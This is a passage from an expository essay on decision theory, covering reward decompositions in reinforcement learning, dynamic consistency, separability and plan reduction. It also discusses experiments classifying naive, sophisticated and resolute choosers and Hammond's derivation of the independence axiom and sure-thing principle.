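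Schwarz rejects both models. By the first, a life of eleven stages worth 1 each is better than a life with a single stage worth 10. More generally, a barely tolerable life can always beat a short and happy one if it lasts long enough. He sees nothing irrational in preferring the short life. The result also depends on where we put the zero. If we subtract 2 from the utility of every stage, the long life is worth −11 and the short one 8. Taking averages fixes this but creates new problems. Adding a miserable stage worth −5 to six stages worth 10 then does less harm than adding three decent stages worth 3, since the averages are about 7.9 and 7.7. Schwarz objects to the second model because a chess player might prefer some wins to others.

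His solution is to treat the whole sequence of stages as the outcome, with a utility that measures how much the agent, at the time of its first choice, prefers that sequence to others. He doesn't assume that this utility divides into utilities for the stages, so it is the kind the recursion requires. Someone who wants a running total has to defend that assumption as well.

### What memoryless preferences imply

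The most precise statements of that assumption come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Two papers identify the preferences for which this is true.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider an agent that moves between states. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, and a trajectory is a finite sequence of transitions. They assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over trajectories. By themselves, these axioms permit any ranking of trajectories, including Ann's. The authors then add an axiom of memorylessness. For any trajectory τ that ends in a state s, and any lotteries L and M over trajectories that start from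 s:

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

In other words, what has already happened never changes how the agent ranks what could come next from the same state. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a utility function of the following form represents them:

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

Here t is a transition, τ is the trajectory that follows it, r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The empty trajectory has utility 0. So each transition needs two numbers, one for its own value and one for how much it scales the importance of everything afterward.

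In the key step of the proof, memorylessness implies that the agent ranks lotteries over continuations τ the same way whether or not t comes first. So u(τ) and u(t·τ), as functions of τ, are both utility functions for the same preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that two such functions can differ only in their zero and their unit. The change of zero is r(t) and the change of unit is m(t).

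The multiplier is there because memorylessness preserves the order of the agent's preferences but not their strength. Suppose Ann can have a good main course worth 8 or a plain one worth 4, and a peppery starter is worth 1 but halves her enjoyment of whatever follows. With the starter, the two meals are worth 5 and 3 in total, so she still prefers the good main course, but by 2 instead of 4. Now suppose she dines only if a coin lands heads. She can choose the good main course on heads and nothing on tails, or the plain one on heads and a voucher worth 3 on tails. The first gamble has the higher expected value without the starter, by 4 to 3.5, but the second does if the starter comes with dinner, by 3 to 2.5.

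To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity, which rules out this kind of reversal. For any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, lotteries L and M that start from s, lotteries N and K, and probability p:

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. The gambles can set the agent's preference between L and M against its preference between N and K, so the past may not affect even the strength of a preference. Every multiplier can then be 1, and u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

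They also consider agents that care only about where they start and finish, as in chess but not in gymnastics, where the movements themselves are scored. For these agents, the utility of a trajectory is φ(final state) − φ(initial state), where φ assigns a number to each state. This result rests on an axiom stronger than additivity, so when the final state settles the outcome, Schwarz's second model is a special case of his first.

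The theorem also fixes the zero of the reward scale. In a plain sum, a reward of 0 means that the agent is indifferent between taking the step and stopping before it, so the rewards are unique except for their unit. Subtracting 2 from every reward describes an agent with different preferences. But Schwarz's other objection still applies, because with a plain sum, enough repetitions of any step with a positive reward will outweigh any single good stage. A multiplier below 1 can prevent this. At 0.9 per stage, eleven stages worth 1 come to about 6.9, which is less than a single stage worth 10. However, the agent then cares less about later stages just because they are later.

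### A discount for each step

Bowling and colleagues reach almost the same formula from a different axiom. Their histories are sequences of observations and actions, and the environment may itself depend on the whole past. To the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms they add temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over histories, the agent is indifferent between

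1/(γ(t)+1) (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) B

and

1/(γ(t)+1) (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) A.

If we write this as an equation between expected utilities and multiply by γ(t) + 1, we get

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So putting the step t before two histories, A and B, multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). If B is the empty history, with utility 0, then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the five axioms.

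We can use the equation to check whether a discount would fix Ann's running total. Let d be the utility of a single meat dinner minus that of a single fish dinner. After fish, meat is better by 10 − 6 = 4, so γ(F) × d would have to be 4. After meat, it is worse by 8 − 5 = 3, so γ(M) × d would have to be −3. Since neither discount can be negative, d would have to be both positive and negative. Bowling and colleagues identify a similar failure in an example by David Abel and others, where the goal is to take different actions in two places.

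Their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. Values above 1 make sense for a step that makes everything after it matter more, as a wine course might for someone who will drink wine for years. Pitis (2019) had already argued in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* for discounts that depend on the state and action and can exceed 1.

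### Which axiom does the work

In both papers, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms supply a utility for each history, and a single extra axiom breaks it up. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) later showed that this break-up depends little on continuity, one of the original four axioms. Without continuity, an agent can, for example, refuse any added risk of a catastrophe, however small the risk and however large the ordinary gain. Utilities become lists of numbers, which the agent compares by the first entry that differs. Memorylessness still yields a reward for each event and a multiplier on the future, but the reward is now a list and the multiplier a matrix. The paper also amends the memorylessness axiom to allow for events after which nothing matters, which have a multiplier of zero.

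Haskell weakens the other side of the formula. His agents also work out a plan's value one step at a time, but they may combine present consumption with future prospects in ways other than addition, and evaluate risky prospects in ways other than taking an expected value. Both rules can depend on the past. An agent can therefore calculate step by step even if its steps have no separate values.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as a notation whose meaning is the preferences they express, and ask which preferences a given notation can express. They cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a range. An agent with such a goal can't ignore its past, but it may only need to remember the total so far.

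Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that a rational agent's preferences should be memoryless because, if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing possible futures. But the past can affect what an agent prefers even when it doesn't help predict the future. Ann's first order doesn't help her predict the second evening's menu, yet it affects which dish she would rather have. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh accept that some goals don't fit the axiom and propose adding information about the past to the state in those cases.

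Ann doesn't need memoryless preferences to avoid exploitation either. Under the conditions we have set out, her utility function over histories already protects her from a sure loss. She also satisfies a consistency requirement described by Bowling and colleagues, that her ranking of two ways to continue a history must be the same whether that history is certain or only one of several possibilities. They derive it from independence alone, without their extra axiom. The requirement lets her preferences depend on what has happened, but not on what could have happened instead. Researchers can work with such preferences too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assigns values to whole trajectories and explicitly doesn't assume that these values decompose into rewards.

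Using a running total could make Ann certain to end up worse off. Suppose she scored fish the same on both evenings, scored meat lower, and maximised the sum. She would order fish twice, whatever was on the menu, and end up with a history worth 6 to her. Meat followed by fish would have been worth 8, and she could have counted on getting the fish because the kitchen always has it.

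## Dynamic consistency and the principles it is confused with

An agent that follows the recursion never has a reason to drop the plan it started with, because that plan already prescribes the best continuation at each node. Theorists call this property dynamic consistency. The proofs that use it usually also use separability and plan reduction, so people tend to confuse the three, although an agent can satisfy any two and violate the third.

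### The definitions

Dynamic consistency is a condition on an agent's preferences at different points in one decision tree. If the agent likes a plan at least as well as any other at the start, then at every node it can reach by following that plan, it must still like the rest of the plan at least as well as any other way of continuing.

*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) states separability as a condition on behaviour. At any choice node, the agent must choose the same option as it would at the start of a separate tree containing only what it can still reach from that node.

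Plan reduction requires an agent to find two plans equally good if they give the same lottery over outcomes, even if the plans belong to different trees. A 25% chance of an 80% chance of £50 must therefore be exactly as good as a 20% chance of £50.

### One draw, three people

Dana, Eli and Fay value a chance p of winning £x, and otherwise nothing, at w(p) × x. The weight w(p) takes the place of the probability. For all three of them, w(1) = 1, w(0.8) = 0.55, w(0.25) = 0.25 and w(0.2) = 0.2, so they mark down a high chance that falls short of certainty. With prizes taken from *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, their values are:

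- £30 for certain: 30
- an 80% chance of £50: 0.55 × 50 = 27.5
- a 25% chance of £30: 0.25 × 30 = 7.5
- a 20% chance of £50: 0.2 × 50 = 10

They prefer the sure £30 to the 80% chance of £50, but prefer the 20% chance of £50 to the 25% chance of £30. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because dividing both chances by the same number (here, four) reverses the preference. It violates independence, since the second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing.

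Now suppose all three enter a draw, each with a 25% chance of winning. Losers get nothing, and whoever wins can then choose between £30 and an 80% chance of £50.

Dana considers the overall chances beforehand and plans to gamble if she wins the draw, because that plan is worth 10 and the safe plan 7.5. Once she has won, she evaluates the remaining choice on its own and takes the £30. Eli makes the same plan and carries it out. Fay starts from the later choice, where £30 is worth more to her than the gamble, and then multiplies by the weight for winning the draw. So the safe plan is worth 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 to her and the risky plan 0.25 × 27.5 = 6.875.

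| | Plan before the draw | Choice after winning | Choice if there is no draw | Choice between the single-stage lotteries | Principle broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Gamble | £30 | £30 | 20% chance of £50 | Dynamic consistency |
| Eli | Gamble | Gamble | £30 | 20% chance of £50 | Separability |
| Fay | £30 | £30 | £30 | 20% chance of £50 | Plan reduction |

Dana treats the choice after the draw as she would if there had been no draw, and she values each plan by its overall lottery, so she satisfies separability and plan reduction. Eli keeps to his plan and also values plans by their overall lotteries, but he would take the £30 if there had been no draw. Fay never changes her mind, and she ignores the draw once it is over, but she values the same 20% chance of £50 at 6.875 when it comes in two stages and at 10 when it comes in one.

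Each of them breaks one of these principles because any agent that violates independence must break at least one in some tree. The economist Mark Machina chose Eli's solution when he defended such preferences in 1989. Fay's has received less attention. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, suspects that this is because giving up reduction makes probabilities in trees awkward to calculate, even though experimental subjects often violate reduction.

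### Consistent preferences and consistent behaviour

If Dana were sophisticated, it would be harder to say whether she is dynamically consistent. Suppose she can skip the draw and take £8 instead. She foresees that she would take the £30 if she won, which makes the draw worth 7.5, so she takes the £8. She has then done exactly what she set out to do.

Sources disagree about whether a sophisticated chooser violates dynamic consistency. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, says it does not, because its later choices match the plan it adopted. Etchart-Vincent counts it as inconsistent. Because plans can't be observed, she compares the agent's choices in the original tree with its choices in a second tree, where it has to fix them all before any chance event. If Dana could bind herself like this, she would enter the draw and gamble, a plan worth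 10 to her. Etchart-Vincent uses "behavioural consistency" only for the weaker property of carrying out whatever one has settled on.

By the definition above, Dana's preferences are inconsistent no matter how cleverly she manages them. Her foresight only keeps the inconsistency from leading to a broken plan. This matters when we read the experiments, because some experimenters count sophisticated subjects as consistent.

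Lotito points out an even weaker usage in some of Peter Hammond's work, where an agent's choices count as consistent as long as they carry out some plan or other. Every path through a tree carries out some plan, so no agent could fail this test.

### The two meanings of consequentialism

Machina calls separability "consequentialism", since an agent that satisfies it looks only at the consequences still ahead. Hammond, in a series of papers in the 1980s, used the same word for a principle closer to plan reduction. He starts from the idea that an agent should judge acts only by their consequences. What the agent ends up with in a tree should then depend only on which consequences, or lotteries over them, the tree makes available, and not on the order of choices and chance events.

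By Machina's usage, Fay is a consequentialist and Eli isn't. If we apply Hammond's idea to whole trees only, Eli is the consequentialist and Fay isn't, because Eli gets the 20% chance of £50 whether he faces the draw or the single-stage lotteries, while Fay gets a different lottery in each case. Even then, Hammond's idea is not quite the same as plan reduction. Dana values every plan by its overall lottery, but because she departs from her plan, she also ends up with different lotteries in the two trees.

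Hammond's hypothesis becomes stronger when it also applies to the part of the tree that remains after each choice. The chapter *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* derives dynamic consistency, separability and a reduction principle from this one hypothesis. So when an author argues from "consequentialism" to expected utility, we need to check whether the word means one of the three principles or an assumption that implies them all.

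Neither meaning settles what a consequence is. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, requires a player's ranking of two strategies to depend only on the probabilities the strategies give to consequences, which game theorists usually identify with complete histories. In Perea's example, someone leaves a room during an argument with his friend Barbara. He slams the door if he thinks she would have shouted at him had he stayed, and closes it quietly otherwise. He is a consequentialist if consequences include what Barbara would have done, but not if they include only what actually happens.

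Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, the principle he relies on for backward induction, fits Machina's meaning. Unlike the condition that Cubitt and colleagues use, it is about what is rational, so people's behaviour can't violate it directly. Gustafsson's outcomes also include everything the agent cares about. Eli might claim that £30 after a risky draw is a different outcome for him from £30 without one. His two choices would then no longer conflict with the principle, but an experimenter who treats outcomes as sums of money would still record a violation.

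### Changes of taste and responses to news

An agent can change its mind without being dynamically inconsistent. The walker who buys a newspaper for its weather forecast may leave the shop with a waterproof she didn't want when she went in, but her plan was to take it if the forecast was for rain. A plan covers every node the agent might reach, so it already includes a response to any news the tree allows for. If something happens that the tree left out, the agent needs a new tree, and dynamic consistency does not constrain the switch.

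The economist Robert Strotz described the troublesome kind of change in plans in 1956. His consumer picks the best plan for spending over a coming period, then abandons it even though everything has turned out as expected. He ranks the remaining options differently only because time has passed.

Ulysses foresaw a change of this kind. He wanted to hear the Sirens and sail on, but he knew that their song would make him want to steer toward them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. If he had learned on the way that the rocks were gone and the Sirens harmless, steering toward them would have been a sensible response to new information. But the song changed what he wanted without giving him any information relevant to his plan.

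Binding oneself can serve two purposes, which Etchart-Vincent distinguishes using Hammond's example of a potential addict. He would most like to drink for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and the worst result is addiction. He knows that once he has started, he will prefer to go on. He can throw his bottles away to make sure he sticks to his second choice, or try for his first choice by getting someone to stop him after a few drinks. Ulysses bound himself for the second purpose, to get his first choice. Either way, the agent adds an option that the original decision tree lacked. So we can't infer from Ulysses's success that someone who has no way to bind himself should act on a plan he no longer likes.

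### The impatient discounter

Tastes can also change in a regular way. Greg values a payment of x dollars in t days at x/(1+t). He can have $100 in 100 days or $110 in 101 days, and can change his mind until the first payment is due.

| History | Value today | Value on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 on day 100 | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 | 100/1 = 100 |
| $110 on day 101 | 110/102 ≈ 1.08 | 110/2 = 55 |

Today he prefers to wait the extra day for $110, but on day 100 he takes the $100. We can find out when he changes his mind. With d days to go until the first payment, he prefers the larger one if

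110/(2+d) > 100/(1+d),

which is true exactly when d is greater than 9. So he is indifferent on day 91, and from then on he prefers the $100.

To see which discounters avoid this, let D(t) be the weight an agent gives to a delay of t days, so that x dollars in t days are worth D(t) × x. The agent prefers $110 in t+1 days to $100 in t days if 110 × D(t+1) is greater than 100 × D(t), so its choice depends on the ratio D(t+1)/D(t). For Greg, this ratio is (1+t)/(2+t), which is 101/102 when t is 100 but only 1/2 when t is 0. An extra day's delay therefore reduces a payment's value by a larger fraction as the payments get closer. To rule out such reversals whatever the amounts, an agent that discounts by delay must have the same ratio for every t. Then D(t) = δᵗ for some constant δ, which is exponential discounting. If δ is 0.99, for example, $110 a day later is worth 1.089 times as much as $100,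 however far away the two payments are.

If Greg is naive, he can also lose money for certain. Suppose he has a right to the $100 on day 100. Today he would pay up to 8 cents to exchange it for $110 a day later, and on day 100 he would pay almost $45 to change back. A dealer who charges him 5 cents and then $40 leaves him with $59.95 instead of $100.

Greg does not judge each trade without regard to where it leads. On any day s, he has a utility function over complete histories, which gives a history with x dollars on day d the utility

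uₛ = x/(1 + d − s).

If he maximises the expected value of this function whenever there is a risk, he satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms every day. He also satisfies separability and plan reduction, since he looks only at the payments ahead and the shape of the tree makes no difference to him. His trouble is that u₀ and u₁₀₀ rank the same two histories in opposite ways.

At every moment, Greg has the utility function over complete histories that the recursion requires, yet he is dynamically inconsistent because he violates a separate condition, that this function stay the same over time. If he kept today's function, then on day 100 he would still compare 100/101 with 110/102, and he would wait. But valuing whole histories does not require him to keep the function he had a hundred days earlier.

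Greg's case also differs from Dana's. Her preferences over lotteries never change, and she has trouble only because of how she treats risk, while Greg's tree contains no risk.

### Experiments on separate principles

Experimenters usually give each subject many tasks and, to save money, pay out on one chosen at random. This makes each task a branch of a larger tree, so treating the tasks as isolated choices already assumes something like separability. That is a problem for experiments meant to find out which principle people break.

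Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real payments in a way that avoids this assumption. They divided the step from one half of the common ratio effect to the other into four principles of dynamic choice, and gave different decision trees to different groups of subjects. The principle that failed was timing independence, which requires people to make the same choice whether they commit themselves before a chance event or choose after it. Etchart-Vincent defines dynamic consistency by almost the same comparison. Of our three people, only Dana would choose differently depending on the timing. Eli would gamble either way and Fay would take the £30 either way, so the result counts against the view that most people handle risk over time as Eli or Fay does. Cubitt and his colleagues note that most existing theories of dynamic choice include timing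 independence.

Separability held up better, which is surprising because there are several reasons to expect it to fail. Machina's theory predicts that people will behave like Eli. A study of the television show *Deal or No Deal?* found that contestants' willingness to take risks varied with their earlier luck, although contestants with different luck faced different choices. Psychologists have also found that people in a good mood can become more cautious when the risk is serious, so someone who has just survived one risk may not want to take another.

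Cubitt and colleagues therefore tested separability on its own in 2010. Each subject had one paid task, which ended in a choice between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. The first group got this choice straight away. The second group first had to pick one of eight squares, knowing that six were losing squares. The third had to pick six of eight, knowing that only one was a losing square. Both groups had a 25% chance of surviving to make the choice, but the third had to survive six risks in a row. Someone like Eli would be more inclined to gamble in the second and third groups than in the first, and equally inclined in those two. If surviving put people in a good mood and a good mood made them cautious, they would gamble less after surviving, especially in the third group.

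The experiment found no evidence that history made a difference. Some people may still violate separability, since the two effects work in opposite directions and could partly cancel out. But if the effects did partly cancel out, the second and third groups should have differed, unless six narrow escapes lift people's mood no more than one does.

Other evidence suggests that the principle people violate may depend on the probabilities involved. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment that tested dynamic consistency, consequentialism and the reduction of compound lotteries on the same subjects. It found that the level of the probabilities played an important role in violations of reduction.

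### How many people are naive, sophisticated or resolute?

*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito 2009, *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*) reports an experiment designed to classify individuals rather than test principles. Its most informative decision tree is close to Dana's draw but lets her decline to enter. If she declines, she has a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise gets £1. By her weights, declining is worth 1 + 0.25 × 30 = 8.5, so she would most like to enter and gamble (10), but would rather decline than enter and take the £30 (7.5).

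A naive Dana enters, meaning to gamble, but if she wins she takes the £30 instead. She gets £30 or nothing, whereas declining would have given her £31 or £1. If the same draw decides both payoffs, she is £1 worse off whatever happens. A sophisticated Dana declines, and a resolute one enters and gambles.

Hey and Lotito point out that subjects asked for their plans have no incentive to answer honestly unless they must carry out the plan they report, and that this requirement would turn the task into a precommitment problem. The question could also give them the idea of planning. The experiment therefore had 50 students at the University of York bid for the right to play each of twelve trees, as well as play all of them. A naive subject overvalues a tree in which she will later change her mind, whereas a sophisticated subject anticipates the change and values the tree less.

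Subjects in such experiments also give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time when asked the same question twice. Hey and Lotito therefore fitted a model of each type to every student's 24 bids and decisions and assigned each student the type that fitted best.

| | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 students | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| The 28 who clearly departed from expected utility | 15 | 12 | 1 |

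The second row is the better guide, because the three types behave identically if they maximise expected utility. However, it covers only 28 people. The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito. They suggest that the students, who had 15 minutes to practise and bid on each set of four trees, used the time to work out a strategy and saw that it was better to stick to it. They also warn that economic models of people who discount as Greg does usually assume a sophisticated consumer, and so may describe few real consumers.

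### Unknown probabilities

In all these experiments the subjects knew the probabilities. When people don't know them, the problem is called ambiguity. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer bets with known probabilities.

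Suppose such a person will learn whether the ball is yellow before having to choose. In the second pair of bets, she plans to choose black if it isn't. Once she learns that it isn't, both pairs become a choice between red and black. Separability requires her to choose the same colour in both, but dynamic consistency requires her to choose red in the first and black in the second.

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave subjects a variation of this problem and had them choose both before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles, while most ambiguity-averse subjects broke at least one. The ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to keep consequentialism (in Machina's sense) than dynamic consistency, which agrees with the 1998 and 2010 results. When people can't satisfy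 both principles, they tend to judge the remaining options afresh, as Dana does.

Attempts to sort people into types under ambiguity agree much less. Georgalos (2016) used data from an experiment on investment portfolios and found that most subjects who were not neutral toward ambiguity were sophisticated, and few were naive or resolute. This is nearly the reverse of what Hey and Lotito found.

In a more recent experiment, *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* by Caferra, Hey and colleagues asked economics students at the University of Bari to divide a sum of money between left and right. Chance picked a side, the students divided the money they had put there between left and right again, and chance picked a second time. The students could only estimate the probabilities, from a box of squares that kept switching between two colours. Each student played 35 rounds; 58 students were paid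 according to one of their rounds, and another 58 were not paid.

| Best-fitting type | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 56.9% | 67.2% |
| Resolute | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Myopic | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Sophisticated | 1.7% | 0% |

Caferra and colleagues find these results reassuring because, by their definition, only the myopic subjects are dynamically inconsistent. But their myopic type treats each stage as if it were the last. The Bari study has no category for the naive type in the York experiment, who considers the whole tree, makes a plan and later departs from it. So the drop from a half to a twentieth is not evidence that unknown probabilities make people consistent.

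Sophisticated subjects are also hard to distinguish from expected utility subjects. For most of the paid students, the two models fitted almost equally well, and the comparison method penalises the sophisticated model for its two extra parameters. Some of the 57% may well have been sophisticated people whose aversion to ambiguity was too slight to detect.

### From behaviour to norms

Naive choice may be irrational even if half of all people choose naively, so its frequency alone does not support the case against independence. Some violations of independence may not reflect people's preferences. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* recounts an argument by Graham Loomes that random errors can produce part of the effect. The two lotteries in the scaled-down pair differ little in expected utility, so people are more likely to pick the wrong one.

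Still, the data are relevant to arguments that start from people's considered judgments. Defenders of Allais's pattern point out that few people feel they have made a mistake. If those who show the pattern mostly keep separability and abandon their plans, their choices give little support to Machina's defence, which requires them to keep their plans and give up separability. But a single choice in a laboratory isn't a considered judgment. Better evidence would come from subjects who saw the conflict between their plan and their later choice and then decided which to keep.

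Experiments can also test whether people are able to do what a norm requires. Etchart-Vincent argues that we should judge a way of choosing partly by whether it is psychologically feasible, and critics of resolute choice doubt that anyone can act against a present preference for the sake of an old plan. The 20 resolute students at York may be counterexamples, but their choices have two possible explanations. A student who gambled after winning the draw may have wanted the £30 and overridden that wish. Or, like the agents Machina describes, the student may have preferred the gamble by then because of the risk they had already taken. Only in the first case would the student have done what the critics doubt anyone can do, but the bids and decisions would be the same in both.

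## How consistent choice in trees yields the sure-thing principle

Dana, Eli and Fay each had to break a principle of sequential choice because they violated independence. In 1988, Peter Hammond proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in every decision tree must satisfy both independence and the sure-thing principle. If his premises are requirements of rationality, they also justify the part of the recursion that the Upfront Money Pump could not justify, in which the agent multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the results.

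### Hammond's theorem

Hammond starts from behaviour. For every choice node, a behaviour rule specifies which options the agent might take there, and it can specify several if the agent doesn't mind which. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates the premises of the 1988 theorem:

1. The rule covers every finite decision tree in which all branches at chance nodes have positive probabilities. Any outcome can appear at any end of any tree.
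2. At each choice node, the agent might take exactly the options it might take if the tree began there.
3. Which lotteries the agent might end up with depends only on which lotteries are available. This is Hammond's consequentialism, applied to parts of trees as well as whole ones.

From these premises, Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Conversely, any such ranking generates behaviour that meets all three premises. If the agent's behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities in the tree, the agent maximises expected utility. The 1988 theorem also allows event nodes, where the next branch depends on an uncertain event with no given probability, and he derives a version of the sure-thing principle for these nodes.

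Hammond calls premise 2 dynamic consistency, but we have been calling it separability. He points out that even a naive agent satisfies it. Eli violates it, while Dana and Fay violate premise 3, because they end up with different lotteries depending on whether they face the draw or a direct choice.

Premise 1 requires the agent to have a rule even for trees it will never face, because independence covers all lotteries A, B and C and all probabilities p, and each combination needs its own tree. It also requires that the same outcomes can occur in all of these trees, though some critics deny that they can.

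The premises imply transitivity, and the argument involves no payments. A lottery is acceptable from a set if the agent might end up with it when that set is available, and A is at least as good as B if A is acceptable from the set containing just A and B. Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C. When all three are available, the agent must end up with one of them, so at least one is acceptable.

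- Suppose C is acceptable. In a tree where the agent either takes A or moves on to a choice between B and C, it might then move on. At the second node, B is acceptable too, so B is acceptable from all three.
- Suppose B is acceptable. By the same reasoning, with A and B at the second node, A is acceptable from all three.

So A is acceptable whichever we start with. Now suppose the agent can either take B or move on to a choice between A and C. Since A is acceptable when all three are available, it must be acceptable at the second node, so A is at least as good as C.

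Alex's cyclic preferences don't allow any such rule. If A were acceptable from his three computers, he could face a tree that offers B or a later choice between A and C, and he would never take A in that tree. Hammond found a similar connection in 1977. According to the abstract in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, a University of Warwick list of his papers, an individual's one-off choices of a policy can always be expanded into consistent sequential choices if and only if the one-off choices correspond to an ordering.

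### The step to independence

The role of each assumption is clearer if we replace Hammond's premises with separability, dynamic consistency and plan reduction. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* uses this division, which it takes from a 1996 paper by Robin Cubitt.

Take a tree that begins with a chance node. With probability p, the agent gets to choose between A and B. Otherwise, it gets C. Suppose it prefers A to B in a direct choice.

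1. By separability, it also prefers A to B at the choice node, because it can no longer get C there.
2. Suppose that at the start it liked the plan of choosing B at least as well as the plan of choosing A. Choosing B would then be a best plan, and by dynamic consistency the agent would have to like B at least as well as A at the choice node. It doesn't, so at the start it must prefer the plan of choosing A.
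3. By plan reduction, that plan is exactly as good as the lottery pA + (1−p)C, and the other plan is exactly as good as pB + (1−p)C.

So the agent prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C.

Independence as we first stated it also runs in the other direction, from a preference between the mixtures to a preference between A and B. The three steps leave one exception. An agent could be indifferent between A and B at the choice node and still have preferred one of the plans at the start, since our definition of dynamic consistency allows that. Hammond's premises rule it out. If Acc(F) is the set of lotteries acceptable from F, they imply that

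Acc({pA + (1−p)C, pB + (1−p)C}) = {pL + (1−p)C : L is in Acc({A, B})}.

If A and B are both acceptable, so are both mixtures. This extra result isn't required for expected utility theory, though. Gustafsson (2020) notes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that the direction we have proved is enough when combined with completeness, transitivity and continuity.

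### From chances to events

The same reasoning works with an event E in place of the probability p. Suppose the agent will learn whether E has happened. If E has happened, the agent chooses between X and Y. Otherwise, the agent gets Z. The plan to choose X corresponds to Savage's act f, and the plan to choose Y corresponds to his act g. Plan reduction now means that two plans are equally good if they lead to the same outcome in every state of the world.

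If the agent would prefer X to Y after learning that E has happened, then by the three steps above it prefers f to g now. Replacing Z with W turns f and g into f′ and g′ but leaves the choice node after E unchanged, so the agent would still prefer X there and must prefer f′ to g′. The same argument applies if it would prefer Y to X. If it would be indifferent between X and Y, Hammond's premises make it indifferent between f and g and between f′ and g′. So we have shown, without using a probability for E, that the agent's preference between f and g always matches its preference between f′ and g′, which is the sure-thing principle.

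### Branches with zero probability

Hammond excludes chance branches with zero probability because otherwise the agent would have to be indifferent between all lotteries. Suppose p is 0 in the tree above. The plans of choosing A and of choosing B then both reduce to C, so the agent is indifferent between them at the start and both are best plans. If dynamic consistency applies even at a node the agent has no chance of reaching, the agent must also be indifferent between A and B there. By separability, it is then indifferent between A and B in a direct choice too, whatever lotteries they are.

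This restriction does little harm for a single agent, because we can remove branches that have zero probability. In game theory we need those branches, because checking whether a set of strategies is in equilibrium requires asking how the other players would respond if one of them deviated, and in equilibrium a deviation has zero probability. Hammond therefore allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number, and derives independence for them as well. With further assumptions, his agent compares lotteries first by ordinary expected utility and then uses infinitesimal probabilities to break ties.

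For events, the same restriction rules out what Savage called null events, which an agent ignores when it compares acts. Savage's principle permits them, but in Hammond's version an agent that would prefer X to Y after learning E must prefer f to g now, so it can't ignore E.

Hammond (2022) proves a newer form of the theorem in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. His agent has a separate ranking for every event it might have learned, and each ranking only compares lotteries two at a time. The family of rankings is "prerational" if some behaviour rule, defined for every finite tree, always leads to exactly those available lotteries that the agent has no reason to regret choosing. This must hold both at the start and from every later node. The family is prerational if and only if every ranking is complete, transitive and satisfies independence, and the rankings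 together satisfy the strict sure-thing principle.

Hammond uses "regret" to mean seeing on reflection that a choice was an error, not disappointment at bad luck. In an example he takes from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to pay $93.85 extra for a radio because the difference seems trifling. He would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car, and on reflection he sees that he has made an error. An agent can predict such regrets before it chooses.

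The 2022 version lets the agent revise its plans at every node, because only actual behaviour counts, but it now makes premise 3 part of the definition of prerationality. Eli would reply that he may have good reason to choose a lottery in one tree that he would regret choosing in another, depending on the risks he has already run. Completeness also comes too easily. An agent faced with two options must do something, and Hammond infers its preference or indifference from what it might do. Someone who cannot compare two careers will also end up in one of them, but that doesn't show that she ranked them.

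### The Allais case as a tree

Ines has the preferences that Allais described. Gustafsson uses these four lotteries:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
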